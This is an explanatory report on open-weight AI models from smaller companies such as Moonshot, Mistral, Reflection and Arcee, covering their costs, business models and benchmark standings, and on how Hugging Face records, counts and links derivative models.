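# Open AI Models from Small and Mid-Sized Companies, and the Governance of Model Hubs

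## What open-weight models, their makers and model hubs are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download. People who have the parameters can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and, if the licence permits, publish the altered version. The models behind ChatGPT, by contrast, are closed. OpenAI keeps them on servers it controls, and customers use them over the internet. Large technology groups and many companies that do little besides AI publish open-weight models. Most people find these models, and modified versions made by others, on hosting sites known as model hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face.

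### Weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. To run the model, a user also needs the architecture, which is the plan for combining the numbers, and the inference code, which is the program that carries out the arithmetic. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts all three together as the model.

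The files can be very large. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, but few people can run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or roughly 1.6 terabytes, in a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* repository. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own service, lists eight of its GB300 chips as the test hardware.

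### What developers publish and what they keep back

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's AI definition, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. An open-weight release needs only the parameters. The Open Source Initiative says such releases leave out the training code and the training data, or a full description of the data.

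People disagree about whether open-source AI developers must release their training data or only information about it. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) reports that many developers think a true open-source model must come with the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that developers can often legally train on material that they may not share, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a small niche. The organisation's definition therefore requires developers to share the data they legally can, say where others can get public or purchasable data, and describe the rest in detail. As a result, outsiders cannot always repeat the training exactly.

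Kimi K3 counts as a weights-only release, although Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including a library for communication during training and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot did not release the training data, and NVIDIA's listing marks the data's size, collection and labelling as undisclosed. Without the data, outsiders can run and modify Kimi K3 but cannot rebuild it.

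Olmicro, by comparison, is a set of five small language models that the Seattle research institute Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a release of the whole training process: weights, training data, code and evaluation results. Ai2 also released 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use these to look for when a model acquires an ability, or to restart training from that point and try something else. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Fully open models tend to be behind in ability as well as size. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on a fully open family from Swiss public institutions, that such models still trail their open-weight peers.

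Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The 27 releases they classed as open-weight met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 they classed as open-source or reproducible met 16.07. None of the open-weight releases met the criterion for access to training code, while all of the others did. Islam and Zaman note that part of this gap comes from their method, because they used the availability of code and data to sort the releases. Even so, the best-documented open-weight release met 10 criteria, fewer than the 14 met by the worst-documented release in the other group.

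People often use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company calls the model "open-source", although its own model card says "open-weight". Nobody enforces the use of "open-source". While drafting its definition of open-source AI, the Open Source Initiative had volunteers test it on existing models. Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, and Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, but the organisation does not treat those results as certifications and does not plan to review individual systems. Readers therefore have to check what a developer published to know how open its model is.

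### Which companies count as smaller developers

A smaller developer is a company whose main business is AI models and that is not part of a large technology group. Examples are Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral AI in France. The definition excludes Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as well as Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Microsoft (Phi). It also excludes Ai2 and the Swiss universities behind Apertus, because they are not companies.

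The line between smaller and larger companies is blurred. Several of these start-ups are worth billions of dollars, and Moonshot and Z.ai compete directly with much larger groups. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. Moonshot says the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, rivals top American models at coding (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had put its weights on Hugging Face by early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

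A company's size is also a poor guide to the size of its models. Google publishes a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, while Moonshot, a far smaller business, publishes a model with 2.8 trillion. Smaller developers all lack a parent company that can fund them with revenue from a search engine or an online shop.

### Four kinds of derivative

People who download a model often change it and publish the result, called a derivative model. Hugging Face sorts derivatives into four kinds.

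A *fine-tune* is a model that someone has trained further on new data, which changes its weights. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an openly available language model, on more than 130 million posts from a notorious message board (Gorwa and Veale, *Moderating model marketplaces*, 2024).

An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that a user loads together with the base model, whose own weights do not change. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which stores the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 for that grid has 131,072, less than 1% as many. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of teaching notes, recommends that beginners who have adapted Google's Gemma publish just the adapter and its configuration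 file rather than another full copy of Gemma.

A *quantised copy* of a model stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so quantising can make a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. In February 2026 a Hugging Face user called MikeRoz uploaded a quantised copy of MiniMax's M2.5.

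A *merge* combines the weights of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no further training. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* gives the example of a merge of two seven-billion-parameter models, InfinityRP and Layla.

These operations can be applied in sequence. For example, one person can merge two fine-tuned models, and another can quantise the result. A model's lineage is the chain of steps back to the original base model.

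Outsiders seem able to do more with weights alone than the "superficial fine-tuning" the Open Source Initiative describes. Fine-tuning on the message-board posts changed GPT-J's behaviour drastically, and this sort of fine-tuning requires the weights and a new dataset, not the original training data. The lack of the original data matters much more to someone who wants to find out why a model behaves as it does, or to train a corrected version from scratch.

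### A repository from upload to download

A hub stores each model in a repository. On Hugging Face this is a folder under version control, so the site keeps a history of every change. A company with a finished model creates an account and a repository, then uploads the weight files. It can keep the repository private while it prepares the release. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to give each variant of a model its own repository and to save the weights in a format called safetensors. Hugging Face considers safetensors safer and faster than pickle, an older Python format.

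A configuration file, usually named config.json, accompanies the weights. It records the details of the architecture, such as the number of layers, which the loading software needs to arrange the weights. Language models also need files for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model works on.

The developer then writes the model card, the page that visitors see first. Hugging Face asks the developer to describe the model, its intended uses and limits, its training and datasets, and its evaluation results. The card begins with a block of labelled fields for the language, task, datasets, licence and base model. Hugging Face uses these fields to filter searches and to link a derivative to its base model. Software fills in some of the fields, but the uploader controls them, and if a fine-tuner leaves out the base model, visitors may see no link to it.

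The licence tag is one of those fields. The uploader picks a common licence from a menu, or chooses "other" and supplies a name and a link. On the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the tag is "kimi-k3.1-pro" because the company wrote its own terms. The tag only names the licence, and the terms are in a separate document. For Kimi K3, that document is Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), which covers the weights, configuration files, code and documentation.

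Before making the repository public, the developer can switch on gated access. Visitors must then share their username and email address with the developer before they can reach the files, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. The developer can also add other requirements. For example, Hugging Face's demonstration page, *My-Gated-Model*, requires visitors to agree to a custom licence and hold a particular research-training certificate. Access goes to individual users, never to a whole organisation. Developers can also use gates for purposes other than limiting access. The Apertus team gated its fully open models to record that users accept its acceptable-use policy and to send them updates.

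Each public repository also has a discussion page, the Community tab, which Gorwa and Veale liken to a mini forum. Users ask questions there, report faults and propose changes to the files. They can also submit evaluation results for someone else's model, and Hugging Face marks these results with a "community" badge.

Downloading a model is easy. The model page supplies a few lines of code, and when a user runs them, a software library fetches the files, builds the architecture from the configuration and loads the weights into it. The user then has a complete copy. The developer can later rewrite the model card, add a gate or delete the repository, but these changes don't affect copies that people have already made.

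### Hugging Face and the other hubs

Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies on its platform in September 2026. These figures come from *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which Nvidia's chief executive announced the agreement to buy the company. Huang also listed 500,000 datasets and a million applications. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) calls the 200,000 companies "enterprise clients", which suggests they pay, but Huang wrote only that they use the platform.

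Hugging Face has grown fast. In its spring 2026 review, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. About half of those models had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most popular, or 0.01% of the collection, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Other sites do part of the same work, or a neighbouring job:

- Civitai specialises in models that generate images, many of them adapters and fine-tunes by hobbyists.
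- ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is a general hub like Hugging Face and serves mainly Chinese developers.
- GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site for software code, so developers tend to put their training and inference programs there and the large weight files elsewhere, although it hosts some models too.
- Kaggle, a Google company, grew up around data-science competitions and offers datasets, models and online notebooks in which people can run them.
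- Ollama is first of all a program for running models on one's own computer, and it comes with a library of models, largely quantised, that users can fetch with a single command.

One model can appear in several of these places at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for example, links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Removing a model from one hub therefore does not by itself take it out of circulation.

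## How smaller companies build, fund and release open models

Training a large AI model costs a smaller developer about $20 million at the low end. Once the weights are on a hub, anyone can copy them for free, and other companies can often sell access to them. The developer therefore has to earn money from something other than the weights, or find investors who are willing to wait.

### Why companies give models away

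One reason a small company may release a model's weights is that it has more customers than it can serve. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. People Moonshot had turned away could then use K3 through another host. Moonshot may lose income this way, but those people stay with its model rather than a competitor's.

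Companies that publish their work can also save each other money on research. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) cites two studies estimating, with wide error bars, that about 80% of the computing for a leading model goes to research and development and the rest to the final training run. If one laboratory describes in detail what worked, others can skip many of the experiments. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories do this so thoroughly that they will be able to keep building models for longer than outsiders expect.

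The analogy with open-source software is limited. People who use an open-source program share the cost of maintaining it by finding bugs and contributing fixes, but people who fine-tune a model rarely improve the original. Lambert concedes that "almost all the cost falls on the model developer". The savings come from other developers publishing as well, so the argument is stronger for Moonshot, which has many open competitors, than for an American start-up whose strongest rivals are closed.

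Customers may also want a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. Mistral AI tells security teams that a closed provider's filters may block legitimate defensive work, whereas a team that holds the weights can decide for itself what to allow. But Lambert expects open models to cost more than closed ones for nearly everyone who just wants a working product, because the big closed services spread their costs over many users. If so, smaller developers need customers who care about control or want to modify the model.

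### How they try to earn the money back

The most direct way to make money from an open model is paid hosting. The developer runs the model on its own servers and charges by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Mistral lists its Large 4 model at $0.68 per million tokens read and $2.09 per million tokens written. Each price is half the higher one shown beside it.

But other companies can host the same weights. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that four providers were selling access to Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open on the day it was released, 15 October 2026. Under Meta's licence, hosts with revenue above $20 million must first sign a separate deal with Meta. Mistral's documentation lists two models from its Chinese competitor Z.ai, which suggests that Mistral earns something from hosting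 models it did not pay to train.

Hosting an open model can bring in little money. Arcee AI, an American start-up, released the finished version of its Trinity Large model in April 2026. By then, people had run 3.4 trillion tokens through the preview on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to AI Beat (2026). If Arcee had collected the finished version's price of $0.90 per million output tokens on all of them, it would have earned about $3.1 million, compared with the roughly $20 million the model cost to build.

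Large customers pay more for deployment and customisation. Mistral installs models on companies' own machines and sells Forge, a product for training custom models. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral says it has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML. This customer list is the best evidence that a smaller developer can build a real business around open weights, though the announcement gives no revenue or profit figures. ASML is also a Mistral shareholder, so it had another reason to become a customer.

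Some companies publish a smaller or weaker model and charge for a better one. Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, launched its FLUX.1 family this way in August 2024. Anyone could use the fastest version under a permissive licence and download a stronger one for non-commercial use. The company kept the best version on its own servers and charged for access. This route protects revenue better than the others, but only because the company doesn't release its best model.

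Governments both buy from these companies and invest in them. Reflection AI, a New York start-up, agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the US Department of Energy and Department of War (Nusca, 2026, *The U.S. has a new horse in the race*). In Europe, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg bought shares in Mistral in a funding round co-led by the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Governments sometimes call what they are buying "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or organisation can run without depending on a foreign supplier.

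Chip-makers provide a lot of the money. Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection and is a shareholder in Mistral, and Samsung led Mistral's latest round. Nvidia has a reason to support open-weight models because every company that hosts one needs chips, so it could gain even if the developer never makes a profit. The developer still needs revenue from customers, which investment doesn't replace.

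### Reflection's Beam

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in March 2024. The company announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion to build open models. In April 2026, before it had released any open models, Laskin put its valuation at $25 billion.

Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is divided into separate blocks and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The whole model has to fit in memory, but the computation per token is closer to that of a 23-billion-parameter model.

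Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models.

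Beam then went through four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted according to the grades it receives. This stage ran on about 10,500 chips and included more than 100 million attempts. It took about 7 million chip-hours, compared with roughly 4 million for pretraining, although most descriptions of training treat reinforcement learning as a finishing step.

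Reflection wanted Beam to finish tasks in few tokens, so it penalised the model for using unnecessary ones. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team applies such a penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up is the shortest answer. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of training, until the model learned to be both correct and brief. Marshall gives an example of how using fewer tokens can save money even at a higher price per token. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug costs 3 cents per fix, while one priced at $2 per million that needs only 10,000 costs 2 cents.

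Reflection says Beam matches Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less computing. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Reflection got that figure by multiplying the number of active parameters by two and then by the average number of tokens generated. The formula leaves out what it takes to read the prompt and run the servers, among other things. Reflection also left DeepSeek, which is known for efficient models, out of its chart of scores against tokens used. The saving may well be real, but customers would have to measure it on their own tasks.

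On coding tests, Beam was level with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and well behind the other Chinese models. Z.ai had already released a newer model, GLM-5.3, in August. The table gives scores in per cent. The first two rows come from Pogorelec and from Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, and the last two come from charts that Mistral published with its weights.

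| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.1 | 81.0 | – | 88.3 | 90.6 | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long software tasks) | 44.4 | 44.0 | 61 | – | 74.2 | 62 (preview) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 3 | – | 40 | 21 | 31 | 41 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (whether a maintainer would accept the code) | 2.9 | – | 17.8 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 19.7 |

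Beam looks much weaker on the newer tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it trailed DeepSeek's model by about 10 points, or roughly a tenth of DeepSeek's score. On version 4.0, it scored 3% to DeepSeek's 31%. Mistral has an interest in making a competitor look bad, but the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis also gave Beam only 18 points on its general index, ranking it 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

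Reflection published Beam's weights on Hugging Face on 16 October under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, reports that it added several quantised versions and "training recipes", which are code templates for fine-tuning. The release also includes tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards, and a small "drafter" model that makes Beam faster by proposing text for it to check. These additions make Beam easier to modify than the weights alone would, including for companies that compete with Reflection in selling customisation. Reflection's hosted service was free during its public beta, and the company had not yet set a price.

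### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October, the day after Reflection announced Beam. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, about twice as many as Beam. Mistral's documentation lists 49 billion as active for each token, but *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion. The model accepts text and images as input and outputs text.

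Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months, on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Its previous large model, Large 3, had 675 billion parameters and needed 3,000 chips of an older type. Mistral presents 4,000 chips as modest compared with what the big American laboratories have. Franzen points out that nobody can check such comparisons properly, because competitors don't publish full figures.

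Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. During the preview, software developers, security specialists and government authorities tried the model through Mistral's servers. The company used their feedback and continued the reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. Early testers also asked for more control over how long the model reasons, so Mistral added low and medium settings. A quantised version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which many companies could afford to buy or rent.

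Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, though its lead is small. It beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.4 points on FrontierCode and GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench, and it roughly tied with GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's combined coding index. It had a larger advantage in efficiency, using 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 trailing in cyber defence, with 51% on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% for another Chinese model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. All these comparisons predate Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

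Reflection says Beam's scores were still climbing when it stopped training, and Mistral reports that its gains showed no sign of levelling off. Both companies could probably have made a better model by paying for more computing time. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, a month before the preview, at a valuation above €21 billion, partly to expand its capacity.

That round, like Reflection's funding, is far beyond the means of most companies that publish open models.

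### Other smaller developers, and Ai2

Moonshot releases the largest models of the group, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Private investors have funded most of this work. Nusca reports that the company was valued at $50 billion after closing what was reportedly its last private round before a Hong Kong stock-market listing planned for 2027.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, publishes the GLM models and went public in January 2026. GLM-5, the first model in the current series, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. Public shareholders now carry part of the risk, and they may press Z.ai harder than private investors did to show that free weights bring in paying customers.

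Arcee had much less to spend. It trained Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters and 13 billion active, on 2,048 Nvidia chips over 33 days. The Decoder reports that this cost $20 million, about half of all the venture capital Arcee had ever raised, so the company can hardly afford an unsuccessful model. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month on rented computing. At that rate, Arcee's whole Trinity budget would last four days. Atkins (2026) explains in *Trinity-Large-Thinking* that Arcee decided to build its own models because it wanted American ones that businesses could own.

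Prime Intellect, which helped Arcee train Trinity's base model, mostly sells computing time and tools for training. It built its own 106-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by further training a base model that Z.ai had published. Prime Intellect had raised only a little over $20 million by March 2025, and starting from another company's weights let it avoid the expense of pretraining. Lambert doubts whether partly closed tools such as Prime Intellect's Lab are open enough for other developers to share the savings.

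Black Forest Labs makes image models, which are far smaller. FLUX.1 had 12 billion parameters. The company began with $31 million from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and raised $300 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $3.25 billion.

Ai2 is a non-profit, so it doesn't have to earn back the cost of a model and can give away the training data and code that companies usually keep private. It relies on donors and grants, including money from Nvidia, rather than on customers and shareholders. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised it $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million for fully open models.

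### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

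A gap in months usually means the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. It can shrink suddenly when a strong open model is released. Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, and Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, so some of the difference between the estimates may be due to that release.

The gap also depends on which skill is measured. A general index averages many skills, and open developers keep up better in some than in others. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. If it succeeded, the model would narrow the general gap more than the cybersecurity gap.

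The three-month delay Raschka describes fits Moonshot better than it fits open models as a group. FutureSearch reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index on 26 November. Tencent's Hy4 came next with 35, then DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 32 to 33. Beam scored 18. A customer who cannot use Moonshot's model for legal or political reasons therefore faces a much longer delay.

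The gap between open and closed models can look very small or very large depending on the test. Arcee's Trinity came second only to Claude Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, a test of AI agents. That result alone would suggest that a $20 million model had nearly caught up with Anthropic. On FrontierCode 2.0, the best open-weight model in Mistral's October comparison scored 19.7%, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2. FrontierCode is private, so developers can't easily train for it. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published, human graders chose Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, over Large 4 in 78% of cases.

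The best open-weight model is probably three to seven months behind what closed companies sell, depending on the task, and most smaller developers seem to be further behind. These estimates exclude models that companies keep for internal use.

### Whether the business can last

Reflection has the most money at stake and the weakest results so far. It has signed a $6.3 billion deal for computing with SpaceX and a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. At $150 million a month, its $2 billion round would pay for about thirteen months of computing. According to FutureSearch, either side can end the SpaceX lease on 90 days' notice. That limits what Reflection would owe if it ran short of money, but SpaceX could also take back the capacity in the middle of a training run.

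In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. One option was an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on the staff and license the technology without buying the whole company. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this could avoid a lengthy review by competition authorities. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *英伟达据悉洽谈追加投资或收购AI初创公司Reflection AI* reported that a deal might come within weeks or the talks might fail. FutureSearch's forecast, which uses standings from late November, still treats Reflection as a separate developer with models to come.

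People who already have copies of Beam could keep using and changing them after an acquisition, because the Apache licence allows it. The next model is uncertain, since Nvidia already publishes its own open-weight family, Nemotron, and might prefer to have Reflection's researchers work on that. Open models would probably continue, but one fewer independent company would be making them.

Nvidia's position is unusual even without a takeover. Reflection, Mistral and Arcee all trained on its chips, and it owns shares in the first two. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, where all three publish. Nvidia benefits from having many developers of open models because they create demand for its hardware. But if Nvidia's interests change, a developer has little bargaining power with a company that is its supplier, shareholder and competitor.

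Companies can also stop publishing their best models or attach more conditions to them. Mistral built its reputation in 2023 on a small model under the Apache licence, then kept its first Large model closed in February 2024. It released Large 3 under Apache in December 2025 but planned a custom licence for Large 4. Moonshot also wrote its own terms for Kimi K3. So far, companies seem to be testing how much they can afford to give away rather than steadily retreating from open release.

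Delaying the release of weights is a milder restriction. Mistral offered Large 4 on its own servers for 23 days before publishing its weights, and Moonshot planned a ten-day gap for K3. During such a gap, nobody else can host the model. A longer delay would bring in more revenue but leave users with weights closer to obsolete.

To address the cost problem, Lambert proposes a consortium in which many organisations pay for one shared open model. Members wouldn't each have to pay for the same research, and Lambert thinks this may become the only affordable way to compete at the frontier with open weights. Lambert says the main reason it hasn't happened is that the best models come from fitting hardware, data and software closely together and changing all of them quickly, and each company wants to do that its own way.

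## How released models are modified, copied and traced

After a company publishes a model's weights, other people can produce far more versions of it than the company does. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by spring 2026. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. A derivative's origin matters to anyone who downloads it, because the derivative may have kept the original's faults and lost its safeguards. The information about origin on a model's page comes largely from the uploader, but researchers can check some of it by comparing weights.

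### The descendants of one Qwen model

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8.2 billion parameters in 36 layers, and lists pretraining as its only training stage. The team also trained this model further and released the result as Qwen3-8B, which it recommends for following instructions in many languages. The two models are the same size, and Hugging Face shows Qwen3-8B as a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B-Base.

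Unsloth's *Qwen3-8B-Base* is a re-upload of Qwen's base model under a different account, but Hugging Face counts it among the base model's 319 fine-tunes. The re-upload has 8 adapters, 113 fine-tunes and 5 quantised copies of its own. Models built on it should start from the same weights as models built on Qwen's original, but they appear one generation further from that original.

Quantised copies exist in several formats for different machines. Unsloth's *Qwen3-8B-Base-bnb-4bit* had 2,289 downloads in a month, about half as many as the re-upload. ggml-org's *Qwen 3* collection offers the models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Its copy of the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) had 37,900 downloads, compared with about 1,200 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

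basecompute's *Qwen3-8B* is for Apple computers. The 4-bit file takes up 4.3 gigabytes and the 8-bit file 7.9, whereas the original needs about 16. These are conversions of existing weights, with no further training, yet in July 2026 Hugging Face listed them among 1,802 "finetuned" versions of Qwen3-8B. The number of fine-tunes on a model's page can therefore include plain copies and quantised files.

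### Who makes the copies people download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied which models people download, using Hugging Face's internal logs for every week from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face. The team counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads.

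Models from unaffiliated individual users rose from 16.5% of downloads up to 2022 to 39.6% in 2024, then dipped to 38.7% in 2025. Hugging Face's spring 2026 review rounds the overall rise to 17% to 39%. Companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0%.

According to Hugging Face, some individuals and small groups mostly quantise, adapt and redistribute other developers' models. Three of these online groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

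Download statistics depend heavily on who gets credit for a repackaged model. If a volunteer quantises a DeepSeek model, a researcher can credit the downloads to the volunteer or to DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues use each method in different analyses. In their ranking of countries, they credit the volunteer, and China has 17.1% of downloads of recent models. According to Hugging Face's review, Chinese models had 41% of downloads over the past year. Hugging Face doesn't explain the review's method, but crediting copies to the original developer would produce a higher figure, as would covering a later period.

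In Longpre and colleagues' data, 49.6% of downloads went to 2,875 models: all those that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of the 265 weeks. The review's attribution of that share to the 200 most popular models is therefore doubtful, and seems to come from mistaking the weekly lists for a single list. Downloads are still very concentrated, since 2,875 models are only about 0.15% of the hub.

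### What download counts miss

A download count measures requests to a server. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts a download whenever a program requests a particular file, usually config.json. This includes requests for the file's details alone, without its contents.

Automatic downloads inflate the figures for some old models. Longpre and colleagues cite OPT-125M, a small model that the serving software vLLM downloads automatically during testing. In many of their analyses, they count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This excludes a lot of automatic traffic, but also downloads by people who still use older models.

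Other downloads go uncounted. The forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains that a program can fetch the weights without requesting the file that triggers the counter, so the uploader sees zero downloads even though people have the model. Downloads of GGUF repositories are overcounted because every GGUF file counts, so copying a repository with eight quantised versions adds eight downloads.

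Public download totals can also decrease. In July 2026, a user reported falling all-time counts for several models in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Someone in the thread suggested treating the decreases as revisions, but outsiders could not tell whether Hugging Face had corrected the figures or made a mistake.

Even an accurate download count would be a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, or download it from ModelScope, which Hugging Face's figures don't cover. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data, so their dataset omits models that Hugging Face or the models' owners had already removed.

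### What the hub records and what uploaders declare

Hugging Face records which account uploaded a file, when it did so and what it changed later. The site began tracking creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date. These records do not establish which weights a file came from.

Hugging Face links a model to its parent based on what the uploader enters in the base_model field of the model card. It then infers which of the four kinds of derivative the model is, and the uploader can override this. The *Hub documentation* advises people who publish quantised copies to state both the parent and the relationship. If basecompute had done so, its files would probably not appear as fine-tunes.

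Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* notes that people can publish models without writing a model card, which leaves no record of the parent model. Hugging Face staff sometimes fill such gaps by hand. One employee, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked the user bartowski to link a quantised model to its parent. Bartowski liked the result and promised to include the link from then on. Another employee, davanstrien, proposed a missing link for a different model in *add base model metadata*, and that model's developer accepted it.

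Hub records could miss many of a model's derivatives. Hugging Face counts 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Some of the extra models may be descendants whose uploaders never named a parent, and others may have only a loose connection to Qwen. Neither figure includes copies whose uploaders don't mention Qwen at all. A cryptographic signature would not help trace these models, because it can show who published a file but not how that person made the model.

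### How traits pass from parent to child

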